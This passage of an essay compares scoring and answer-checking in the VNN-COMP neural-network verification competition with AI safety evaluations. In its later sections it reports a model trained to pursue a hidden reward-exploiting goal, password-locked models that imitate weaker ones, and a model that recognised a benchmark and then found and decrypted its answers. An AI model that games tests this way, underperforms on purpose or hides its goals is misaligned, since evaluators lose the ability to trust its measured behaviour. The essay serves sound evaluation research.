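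The bonus also favoured tools that guessed, because guessing is quick. A fast correct answer earned 12 points and a wrong one lost 100, so the break-even confidence for a guess fell to 100/112, or 89.3%. In 2022 CGDTest came fifth out of 11, although its developers described it as a testing algorithm, which searches for inputs that meet given conditions. It got credit for 304 proofs, and the organisers marked 41 of its answers wrong. On one image benchmark it claimed 72 proofs, one of them wrong. It earned 121 points in speed bonuses there, more than the 100 it lost for the mistake, and finished 5 points behind α,β-CROWN.

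Without the speed bonus, a tool that takes one second scores the same as a tool that takes a hundred, as long as both finish within the time limit. That difference would matter to someone with thousands of properties to check.

### A tool that guesses

SobolBox bases its UNSAT verdicts on sampling, so it is a good test of whether the penalty deters guessing. The table shows its official 2025 results and a calculation of what it would have scored if it had reported only its counterexamples and answered "unknown" otherwise.

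| Benchmark | Proofs credited | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Score | Score from counterexamples alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 118 | 43 | 1 | 78.5 | 23.1 |
| cersyve | 0 | 6 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| cGAN | 9 | 10 | 0 | 90.5 | 47.6 |
| Collins RUL | 19 | 15 | 0 | 54.8 | 24.2 |
| LinearizeNN | 59 | 1 | 0 | 100.0 | 1.7 |
| NN4Sys | 107 | 0 | 0 | 55.2 | 0.0 |
| safeNLP | 795 | 215 | 21 | 64.4 | 19.9 |
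| SAT ReLU | 0 | 10 | 33 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 15 | 17 | 0 | 100.0 | 53.1 |
| Total | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 593.3 | 229.6 |

SobolBox more than doubled its score by guessing. It still came last of the seven tools, as it would have if it had honestly answered "unknown" instead. At least 95% of its claimed proofs counted as correct, which is above the break-even point, so on these figures the guesses were worth making.

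These figures understate SobolBox's errors, however. In the organisers' second scoring, which uses a small tolerance, its wrong answers rise from 55 to 437, of which 403 are on safeNLP. Fewer than two-thirds of its claimed proofs are then correct. Each wrong answer carries a 150-point penalty, which brings SobolBox's raw total on safeNLP to −54,170, yet its overall score falls only from 593.3 to 529.0.

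The reason is that the organisers count a negative total on a benchmark as zero, so SobolBox lost only its 64.4 points on safeNLP. Without this rule, its overall score would have been about 108 in the official scoring and −458 in the second, both below the 229.6 it could have scored from counterexamples alone. Once a tool has reached zero on a benchmark, further wrong answers do not lower its score and the 93.75% threshold no longer applies, so a team that expects to score nothing on a benchmark can only gain by guessing.

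One argument for the floor is that without it, Agate's bug would have produced an enormous negative score that didn't reflect the quality of its method, and one such accident might discourage a new team from entering again. A lower floor, such as −100 per benchmark, would protect newcomers while still heavily penalizing large-scale guessing.

The 2026 version of SobolBox, developed by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, was more cautious. It claimed no proofs on safeNLP, got credit for only 204 in total, and gave two wrong answers. Both wrong answers were on cGAN, which has 21 instances, and their penalties cancelled the points from 19 correct answers. It is hard to know whether the penalty prompted the changes or Das just wanted a more accurate tool.

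### Why ARCH-COMP does not rank

ARCH-COMP avoids all these side effects by giving no points. Its founders doubted that one set of criteria could fit several tools, and the AINNCS results support that doubt. CORA proved the CartPole property for about 2.6% of the intended starting states. Under a rule like VNN-COMP's, this would earn nothing, because the property as stated remains open. Awarding 2.6% of the points would be fair only if difficulty grew in proportion to the volume of starting states covered, which is implausible. VerticalCAS would also be hard to score, because the tools solved easier versions of the problem.

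Without a ranking, a team can attempt a problem too hard for its tool, report how far it got, and lose nothing. The other teams learn from the partial result, whereas a VNN-COMP tool that nearly finishes a proof returns "unknown". A team with a specialised tool can also skip most of the benchmarks without looking bad.

Without a ranking, an engineer choosing a tool has to go through the results problem by problem and check which version each team solved. Unsound claims carry no penalty beyond embarrassment, and teams have less reason to support an inconvenient benchmark. This is tolerable in AINNCS because it has only four tools, and an interested reader can study them all. VNN-COMP 2026 has 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, so most readers would need a summary, and if the organisers didn't provide a ranking, somebody else probably would.

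### Rates and error bars in safety evaluations

Most safety evaluations report a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused or the share of attacks that succeeded. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal rate. In VNN-COMP, a verifier can't score well by always answering "unknown", because that answer earns no points. Safety evaluators need a separate test of harmless requests to catch models that refuse too much. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

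Averages can also hide where the failures are. If a test has 12 categories of harm with the same number of prompts in each, and a model fails on 1% of all prompts, the failures could be spread evenly, or the model could be failing on 12% of the prompts in a single category. The second case might be far more dangerous, depending on the category.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model does best by always guessing. The paper suggests stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 90% means a deduction of 9 points. VNN-COMP's 15-to-1 ratio of penalty to reward corresponds to a threshold of 93.75%.

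That penalty applies to the model's answers about the world. An evaluator who wrongly concludes from a test that a model is safe loses no points. Error bars at least show how strong a conclusion the data can support.

Evan Miller of Anthropic set out the basic methods in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). If a model refuses a share s of n independent prompts, the standard error is

*√(s(1 − s)/n),*

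and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side. For 95 refusals out of 100, the interval runs from about 91% to 99%. A competitor with 92 refusals may well be just as safe.

Prompts are often not independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 50 harmful requests and rewords each one 20 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a request, the 1,000 prompts contain only 50 independent observations, and the true standard error is √20 (about 4.5) times what the formula gives. Miller recommended a correction for such clusters and found that it more than tripled the standard error on some popular benchmarks. He also recommended comparing two models prompt by prompt, because the same prompts tend to be difficult for both and the comparison removes this shared variation. VNN-COMP's data would suit this method, since every tool gets the same instances,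 but its reports give scores to a tenth of a point with no error bars.

The formula fails in the case that matters most for a claim of safety. If 100 attacks all fail, then s = 1 and the standard error is zero, so the result looks certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals based on the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula, are usually much too narrow for small, specialised tests, and recommends other methods that are also easy to use. The UK AI Security Institute developed HiBayES (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework for evaluations with few data points and several levels, such as repeated runs of tasks within a domain.

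If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent trials is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3%, so 100 clean trials are still compatible with a failure rate of 3%. By the same 5% standard, n clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 3/n. To rule out misbehaviour on one task in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 clean trials.

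Even then, the calculation accounts only for chance variation in which trials were run. If the attacks were weak, or the model behaved better because it detected that it was being tested, more trials of the same kind would narrow the error bars but leave the estimate wrong.

### A penalty for false reassurance

An asymmetric penalty for evaluators could start from the consequences of their verdicts. Say that an evaluator must declare before release that a safeguard will hold, that it will not, or that the answer is unknown. Let H be the harm from releasing a model whose safeguard then fails, and D the cost of needlessly delaying a model whose safeguard would have held. If p is the probability that the safeguard holds, approving the release is worthwhile only when

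*D × p > H × (1 − p), or p > H/(H + D).*

VNN-COMP's penalty for a wrong answer is right if wrongly declaring a system safe does 15 times as much harm as delaying it. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, the evaluator needs to be 99.9% confident that the system is safe, and a hundred failed attacks cannot provide that confidence. A false alarm needs a smaller penalty, because an evaluator who reports a jailbreak can share it for others to test.

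Such a scheme would be difficult to run. An evaluator may issue only a dozen verdicts a year, and if each has a 90% chance of being right, there is a 28% chance that all 12 are, so a careless evaluator could look reliable for years. A verdict may also survive only because nobody has tried hard to refute it, as happened for a while with SobolBox's proofs. An evaluation company's losses are also limited, since it can lose its clients and its reputation but cannot pay for a catastrophe.

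If the penalty for a wrong answer is very large, evaluators will protect themselves by always answering "unknown". Developers usually choose the evaluator, and they have little reason to hire one who does that or to accept a contract that discourages evaluators from calling a system safe.

Asking evaluators for a probability instead of a verdict would avoid some of this. Suppose an evaluator states the probability that somebody will publish a working universal jailbreak within 90 days of release, and the score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If a jailbreak appears, an evaluator who said 20% scores ln 0.2 = −1.6, while one who said 1% scores ln 0.01 = −4.6. If none appears, they score −0.22 and −0.01. The evaluator who said 1% therefore scores only 0.21 higher than the other if no jailbreak appears, but 3.0 lower if one does. Evaluators get the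 best expected score by stating their honest estimate.

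## How answers are checked

When two verifiers give opposite answers on the same instance, at least one of them is wrong. The organisers of VNN-COMP usually don't know which, because for most instances nobody has worked out the right answer beforehand.

When tools disagreed on an answer in 2021, the organisers accepted the majority's answer. Brix and colleagues report that this voting scheme, along with the correction for start-up time, affected which tool came third that year. Voting is also less reliable when tools share code, as many do, because their errors are not independent. If three tools give the same wrong answer because they rely on the same faulty library, they outvote a fourth tool that finds a real counterexample.

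Since 2022, a tool that reports a violation has had to write a concrete input to a file as evidence. The organisers run the network on that input. If the output violates the property, every tool that reported a proof is counted as wrong. If it doesn't, or if the file is missing, the tool that reported the violation is counted as wrong. Some tools also record the output they computed, but the organisers ignore it and use their own.

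This rule can penalize a tool that correctly detects a violation but fails to document it. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists 403 "incorrect results (or missing CE)" for the verifier Marabou, where CE stands for counterexample. The figure combines false answers with any correct ones that lacked a documented counterexample.

A tool that reports a counterexample must submit it, because the organisers can check it by running the network once. A tool that claims to have proved that no counterexample exists submits only the word UNSAT. The organisers would have to solve the problem again to check that claim, so they accept it unless another tool finds a counterexample.

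A false proof is not penalized if nobody finds a counterexample. In 2023 no tool found a counterexample on the filtered ViT benchmark, and Marabou reported every property as proved. Those proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used. Brix and colleagues point out that on such a benchmark a program could immediately answer UNSAT (property proved) every time and nobody could show that it was wrong. They suggest including some violated properties in every benchmark. The CIFAR-100 benchmark does, because its proposers deliberately kept images with known counterexamples, which make up about 18% of the total.

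### When two computers disagree

In 2025 the organisers found that even a counterexample could be hard to check. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another.

The cause is rounding. Computers usually store a neural network's numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 is rounded back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors add the same long list of numbers in different orders, so their results often differ slightly. The difference rarely matters, but it can change the verdict when the output is almost exactly at the limit.

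The organisers published two sets of results. The official set accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when they replayed it. The other allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. The table gives the regular-track figures from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, with tolerance | Proofs credited, no tolerance | Proofs credited, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
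| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |

The more lenient rule produces more wrong answers because it is lenient only towards counterexamples, and each counterexample the organisers accept overturns the proofs that other tools claimed for the same instance. All 433 additional wrong answers were proofs that had earned points under the strict rule. NNV dropped from 796.4 points to 697.3 and from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum. The rest of the ranking stayed the same.

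Neither rule was satisfactory. Under the strict rule, SobolBox got credit for 382 sampling-based proofs that did not count under the lenient rule, and many of them were probably false. The lenient rule can penalize a tool for a correct proof. The toy network satisfies y ≤ 1, because its output is exactly 1 for every permitted input. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, any output above 0.9999 counts as a violation, so every permitted input is a "counterexample" and every tool that correctly proved the property gets a penalty.

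A tolerance on the inputs causes the same problem. The input x = 1.00005 is outside the permitted range by less than 0.0001. For that input, the first ReLU returns 1.00005 and the second returns 0, so the output really is above 1. The property doesn't cover that input, but a checker with an input tolerance would accept it as a refutation.

Ladner and colleagues describe the rule that the organisers adopted in 2026. The input must now satisfy the precondition exactly. The organisers then run the network with a fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor, and there are three possible results:

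- If the output violates the property exactly, the tool gets its points and every rival that claimed a proof is wrong.
- If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the rivals' proofs stand.
- If it misses by more than that, the tool's answer is wrong.

For the property y ≤ 1, a tool that submits x = 0.3 as a counterexample therefore gets full points, even though x = 0.3 does not violate the property. A tool that proves the property also gets full points. The organisers call this a compromise. They chose to award points for some inputs that only come close to violating a property rather than penalise a correct proof, or a correct counterexample whose output differed slightly on their machine. A false proof can go unpenalised if the only counterexamples anyone finds are borderline. Fixing the software version makes a borderline verdict repeatable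 but not more correct, since another version might round differently.

Checking still affected the ranking in 2026. The organisers marked 86 of NeuralSAT's answers on safeNLP as wrong, which reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on those instances, it would have finished third, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

### Testing the verifiers

Two benchmarks in the competition contain problems whose answers their creators know in advance, so they can test whether a verifier tells the truth.

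Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU from logical formulas. Each formula has between 2 and 100 variables that can be true or false. Manino generated 50 formulas that some combination of values satisfies and 50 that no combination satisfies, then turned each formula into a small network. The network's first output reaches 1 only if the formula is satisfied. The second output keeps a verifier from cheating with values between true (1) and false (0). One way to do this uses the expression

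*x − ReLU(2x − 1),*

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere in between. A counterexample has to make this output 0 for every variable, so it corresponds to a real solution of the formula.

Four tools solved all 100 instances in 2026. The year before, SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers on this benchmark. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations, and a sampler can easily miss the few that satisfy it. The 2026 version of SobolBox has a separate search for such formulas and never reports a proof on them. It found 49 of the 50 solutions and gave no wrong answers.

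Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* by hiding counterexamples in networks that look robust. They started with random data, chose ten examples per network and planted a counterexample for each, close to the edge of the permitted range. They then trained each network towards two conflicting goals. It had to misclassify the planted counterexamples by only a small margin, because a large error would make them easy to find, and classify everything else correctly, including the inputs that an attack had found in the previous 300 rounds of training.

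Afterwards the researchers attacked each example from 1,000 starting points, with 5,000 steps from each, and with a second collection of attacks. They discarded every instance in which an attack succeeded. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained hidden, spread over 25 of the 26 networks. In two networks they examined more closely, changing a hidden counterexample's inputs by less than 0.001 was typically enough to make the answer correct again.

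Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these 206 instances is wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers and found false proofs from three:

| Verifier | Networks affected | Hidden counterexamples it "proved" absent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two with average pooling | Up to 10 of 10 | Error in the auto_LiRPA library |
| NeuralSAT | Two with average pooling | Up to 10 of 10 | Error in the auto_LiRPA library |
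| Marabou, 2023 version | One with tanh, two vision transformers | 29 of 30 | Unknown, perhaps its use of the Gurobi solver |
| PyRAT | None | 0 | |

An average-pooling layer slides a small window over an image and averages the values inside it. The auto_LiRPA library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and it computed the wrong limits without warning when the window moved by a different distance. Two of the field's strongest tools used the library and so made the same mistake. Under the 2021 rule, the wrong answer would have received two votes. The library's developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Several of the researchers had worked on α,β-CROWN, which makes the finding more credible.

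A clean result on SoundnessBench is weaker evidence, because the networks have only 10 to 75 inputs and use a limited set of operations. PyRAT did not support the vision transformers, so it could not make Marabou's mistake on them.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a version with 60 instances and two networks for the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, so the best tools could now find many of the planted points. PyRAT found only seven. Five tools each got credit for 14 proofs, the most any tool received.

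The competition does not yet use SoundnessBench's known answers. According to its 2025 and 2026 reports, the organisers will explore doing so. For now, a tool that falsely claims a proof on this benchmark is marked wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample, even though the benchmark's creators could supply the one they planted.

### A proof about a different network

A verifier with no bugs can still reach a false conclusion, because most verifiers assume the network computes with exact numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, warned that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They considered one attacker who can choose only the inputs to a fixed network and another who can also supply the network. The second attacker could make even CROWN, a comparatively simple method, give a wrong result.

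Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that more careful arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem. The deployed network also rounds, in ways that depend on the processor, the software and the number of inputs it handles at once. Even a correct proof about the network in exact arithmetic therefore doesn't guarantee what the deployed network will do.

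To demonstrate this, they added a hidden switch to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The switch is a neuron that adds up a list of fixed numbers, much like the sum with 16,777,216 above. Depending on the order or precision of the addition, the result either has no effect or makes the network give wrong answers. One version of the network classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when a graphics processor handled them one at a time, and 98.11% when the same processor handled them in groups of ten.

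The researchers then ran eight verification methods, some in several configurations, on the first 100 test images. A sound verifier should not have certified any image as robust, because in some environments the network misclassifies nearly all of them. All the methods passed on the easiest of the switches that react to the order of addition, but all failed on the hardest of these and on a switch that reacts to precision.

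This result matters most for untrusted networks, because a company that buys a network from a supplier cannot rely on a standard proof to rule out such a switch. The result matters less for a network that nobody has tampered with, where rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly. The hardest switch never fired in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, but they still count it as a failure because a verifier that claims to cover every case should cover rare ones too.

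They describe when a sound verifier would be possible, but they do not offer one. If the deployed network always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and account for each rounding step. The proof would hold only for that deployment environment, and a change of hardware or software could require a new one.

### Proofs that another program can check

SAT solvers once had the same problem with UNSAT as neural network verifiers, and SAT competitions largely solved it by requiring proofs. A solver that reports UNSAT now has to write out a list of logical statements, each following from the earlier ones by a simple step and ending in a contradiction. A separate, much simpler program checks the list, so nobody has to trust the solver. The drawback is that a proof can be enormous. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) needed about 200 terabytes for their proof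 of a problem about Pythagorean triples.

A proof for a neural network could work in a similar way. Take the claim that the toy network's output never exceeds 1.5, and suppose that some x between 0 and 1 gives a larger output. There are three cases:

1. Neither x nor 1 − x is negative. Then y = x + (1 − x) = 1, which is not above 1.5.
2. x is negative. But x is at least 0.
3. 1 − x is negative. Then x is above 1, but x is at most 1.

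The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that each one ends in a contradiction, which takes a few additions. Finding a good way to split a large network into cases is the hard part, but the check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the split. If the checker uses exact fractions, a rounding error in the verifier can cause a proof to fail the check, but it can't cause a false proof to pass.

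Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof production to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, proof production succeeded in almost all cases and added little to the running time. Brix and colleagues suggested a separate category for tools that can produce proofs, and the organisers still describe compulsory proofs as a long-term goal in the 2026 report. One likely obstacle is that the fastest tools rely on graphics processors and rounded arithmetic, so their intermediate results may not be exact enough to pass a strict checker. Proofs for the bigger networks may also have to cover millions of cases.

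SV-COMP, the software verification contest, takes an intermediate approach. A tool that finds an error must supply a violation witness, which describes a path through the program that leads to the error. A tool that declares the program correct must supply a correctness witness, which contains facts that helped it reach that verdict, such as "this counter never exceeds 10". Separate tools, called validators, use these facts to try to confirm the verdict. A correctness witness is only a set of hints, so the validator may still have to do a lot of work, and the validator itself may contain errors. But it gives the organisers a second check that starts from the tool's own reasoning, which VNN-COMP lacks for its UNSAT verdicts.

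### Recording and judging a harmful output

In a safety evaluation, a recorded harmful output serves as a counterexample, and the developer can accept it without trusting the evaluators' methods. Replaying it is harder than in VNN-COMP because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting that should always pick the most likely word. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the server was handling varying numbers of requests together, which changed the order in which it added numbers. VNN-COMP's borderline counterexamples have the same cause, but a language model's next word depends on the words before it, so one tiny difference can change the rest of the answer. After the researchers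 fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Safety evaluators have to decide whether a model's output is harmful. The equivalent check in VNN-COMP takes one comparison of numbers. A large safety evaluation can produce more text than people can read, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge, and that model sometimes makes mistakes.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how often LLM judges agree with people in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. When they asked which of two answers was better and left out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (81%). But when they swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. These figures can't be used to estimate the error rate of a safety judge in 2026, because current models are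 much better and judging preference is different from judging harm. They do show that a judge can agree well with people on average and still have a crude bias, such as sensitivity to the order of the answers.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) studied safety judges. When the style of the answers changed but the harmful content stayed the same, the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. When the researchers altered the answers to deceive the judge, some judges classified every harmful answer as safe.

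An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Let f be the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags, m the share of harmful answers that it misses, and q the share of all answers that it flags. The true share of harmful answers is then

*r = (q − f)/(1 − f − m).*

Suppose a judge flags 5% of a model's answers, and that it wrongly flags 3% of acceptable answers (f) and misses 20% of bad ones (m). The corrected rate of bad answers is 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%. If a different writing style raises m to 44%, the same 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 3.8%. Error rates measured on another model may not apply, so the evaluator needs people to label a sample of answers from the model being tested.

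The judge's false alarms are also easier to catch than the harmful answers it misses, because a person can review the flagged answers and discard the false alarms, but nobody reads most of the others. A false UNSAT likewise goes unnoticed when no tool finds the counterexample.

### Faulty questions

Sometimes the test itself contains errors. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. They estimated that 6.49% of the questions contained an error, such as a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. In virology, a subject in which evaluators want to know whether a model has dangerous knowledge, 57% of the questions examined contained errors.

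Humanity's Last Exam, a newer test of very difficult questions, had a similar problem. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the published literature contradicted the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. Official answers to difficult questions are especially likely to be wrong because few people can check them.

In a dangerous capability evaluation, such errors can produce false reassurance, because a model gets no credit for a right answer. OpenAI ran into this with SWE-bench, which it used to help judge how much its models could do autonomously. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix real software problems, and automated checks decide whether it has succeeded. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI reported that 93 software developers had reviewed 1,699 of the problems. They found that in 61.1% the checks might reject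 a valid solution, and that 38.3% had a description too vague to work from. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the reviewed problems for these and other faults. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 it kept, about twice its previous score of 16%. Those 500 may also have been easier on average, so the faults do not necessarily explain the whole increase.

VNN-COMP's property files can also contain mistakes, as the `>` and `>=` example showed, but a faulty file still defines a precise question, and every tool is given the same one. In a capability test, a faulty question has an answer key that contradicts the facts, so a better model can score worse.

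### What a clean result rules out

A safety evaluation that finds no harmful output gives only a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. If an evaluator runs 300 independent trials and none produces harmful output, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1% (estimated as 3/n, where n is the number of trials). For a model that handles a million conversations a day, that limit allows up to about 10,000 failures a day.

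If the 300 prompts are rewordings of only 15 requests, they are not independent, and the limit can rise to about 18%. The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit for 300 independent prompts doubles to about 2%.

The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. An attacker looks for prompts that work, rather than picking at random from what ordinary users type. Suppose a model fails on a single odd phrase that occurs in one conversation in ten million. A random test of 300 conversations will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate of a failure rate below 1% will be correct. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can use it every time and publish it for others.

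Using deliberate attacks instead of the random prompts makes the test more relevant, but a clean result is still not a proof. Attacks of up to five million steps failed to find any of the 206 counterexamples hidden in SoundnessBench's networks. Those networks had at most 75 inputs, and the attackers could see all of their internal workings. A red team attacking a language model has far more possible inputs to search and usually can't see inside the model.

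Evaluators can at least measure how well they find faults by planting some, as SoundnessBench does for verifiers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

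## Tuning to the test, and models that recognise it

VNN-COMP's evaluation system gives each verifier the name of the benchmark along with the two files and the time limit. Developers can therefore work out the best settings for each benchmark in advance and have the tool look them up. The rules allow this, and Brix and colleagues report that a tool's performance can vary significantly with its settings.

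### Settings for each benchmark

One such setting is how a verifier splits a problem that it can't settle at once. It can divide up the range of inputs, or split a neuron by treating the two cases of its ReLU separately. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so halving every range gives 2⁵ = 32 smaller problems. An image in the CIFAR-100 benchmark has 3,072 inputs, and halving every range would give 2³⁰⁷² problems, so splitting neurons usually makes more sense. PyRAT does roughly this, according to its description in Ladner and colleagues. Other settings control how much work goes into each bound, how many subproblems a graphics processor handles together, and how precisely the tool stores numbers.

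Müller and colleagues record that in 2022 the ETH Zurich team chose MN-BaB's methods by hand for each benchmark or type of network. α,β-CROWN needed IBM's commercial solver CPLEX for only one benchmark that year. In 2026 NNV's developers still tailored their approach to the benchmark, while Agate's developer only reduced the batch size for large networks.

Officially, teams tuned their tools for each benchmark, but in practice they also tuned them for individual networks, using statistics about each network. That isn't necessarily bad for users. A general rule such as "split the inputs if there are fewer than 20" also helps on networks the developers have never seen, though a setting found by trial and error on one benchmark may not.

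Some teams also publish a separate competition version of their verifier. The α,β-CROWN team asks people to use its 2026 competition version only to reproduce the competition results, and the MN-BaB team made the same request in 2022. An engineer who picks a verifier from the ranking and follows this advice will therefore install a different version from the one that was scored. The difference may be small, but the competition doesn't measure it.

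### Fresh instances

The main defence against excessive tuning is to change the instances after the teams have fixed their settings. In 2021 the organisers encouraged benchmark proposers to supply a script that generates new random instances for the final run, and in 2022 they required it. For an image classifier, the script can draw new images from a large collection. A team then gains little by tuning its tool to solve three difficult images, because those images will probably not appear in the final run.

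The networks stay the same, however, so settings that suit a particular network remain useful. Brix and colleagues suggested generating random networks too, which would push developers to build tools that choose their own settings. Some benchmarks also have little that can be randomised. ACAS Xu, for example, has ten published properties and 45 networks, and it had 186 instances in both 2021 and 2026.

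It is less clear how strictly the defence applies now. Müller and colleagues say that participants in 2022 chose their parameters before the final test sets became public. The 2026 report says only that the tool authors provided the parameters, and its rules section doesn't mention random instances. The organisers may well have kept the practice, but readers can't tell from those rules how many of the final instances the teams had already seen.

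Even on completely new instances, a tuned score shows what experts can achieve with their own tool. Brix and colleagues describe tuning as a way for teams to show maximum performance. But a newcomer with an unfamiliar network wants to know how well the tool will do after an afternoon's work, and its many interacting settings are hard to choose without knowing the tool well.

NeuralSAT's developers at George Mason University say that their tool needs no tuning and ran on the competition's benchmarks without any. It came fourth in 2026 with 1,725.5 points, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, and solved 83% as many instances. The gap is a poor estimate of how much tuning helps, because the two tools use different methods and NeuralSAT lost all its points on safeNLP for wrong answers. A better test would be to run the same tool twice on the same instances, once with its default settings and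 once with the team's choices. The 2026 organisers list reducing tuning among their ideas for the future, as Brix and colleagues did after the third competition.

### Getting the most out of a model

Testing a language model for dangerous capabilities has the opposite problem. A criminal or a hostile government may spend months learning how to get the most from a model, so a test by someone new to it would understate the danger. Elicitation is therefore part of the measurement, though it would look like excessive tuning in a verification competition.

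The number of attempts alone can change an evaluation's result. A model with a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt will usually fail a single trial, but its chance of at least one success is 40% over 10 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% over 50. An attacker who can check whether an attempt has worked needs only one success.

Better prompts, tools and extra training can also raise a model's scores. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed these techniques and estimated that most of them improved benchmark results more than training with five times the compute would. The estimates are old and depend on the benchmark, but they show how badly an evaluator can underestimate a model by testing it with a plain prompt.

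Evaluators can test their elicitation methods by hiding a capability in a model and trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the full capability without the password. This is encouraging, but outside evaluators often lack the permission to train the model that this method requires.

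The incentives differ too. A VNN-COMP team tunes its own tool and wants a high score, so it will try hard. An AI company that does a good job of eliciting its own model's dangerous capabilities may have to delay the release. An outside evaluator has no such conflict but knows the model less well. Publishing the prompts, tools, number of attempts and hours of work would at least let readers judge how hard the evaluator tried.

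### Leaked questions and selected scores

A language model can also get a high score because its training data included the test questions or discussions of them. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, because companies train models on enormous amounts of text from the web.

New questions can reveal tuning to a test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. VNN-COMP uses the same idea, but a script can generate new problems for a verification benchmark, whereas people have to write them for a test like GSM8K.

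The other common defence is to keep the questions secret, as with AILuminate's hidden prompts. How well this works depends on who can see them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch disclosed only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the work and, unlike other companies, had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch had kept some problems back.

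Models that can search the web may also find a test's answers there. BrowseComp asks a model to find obscure facts online. *Eval Awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp Performance* (Coleman, 2026) describes two of its 1,266 questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, found the encrypted answers on the web and decrypted them. The questions had not leaked in the usual sense, because BrowseComp's creators had encrypted the answers to keep them out of training data.

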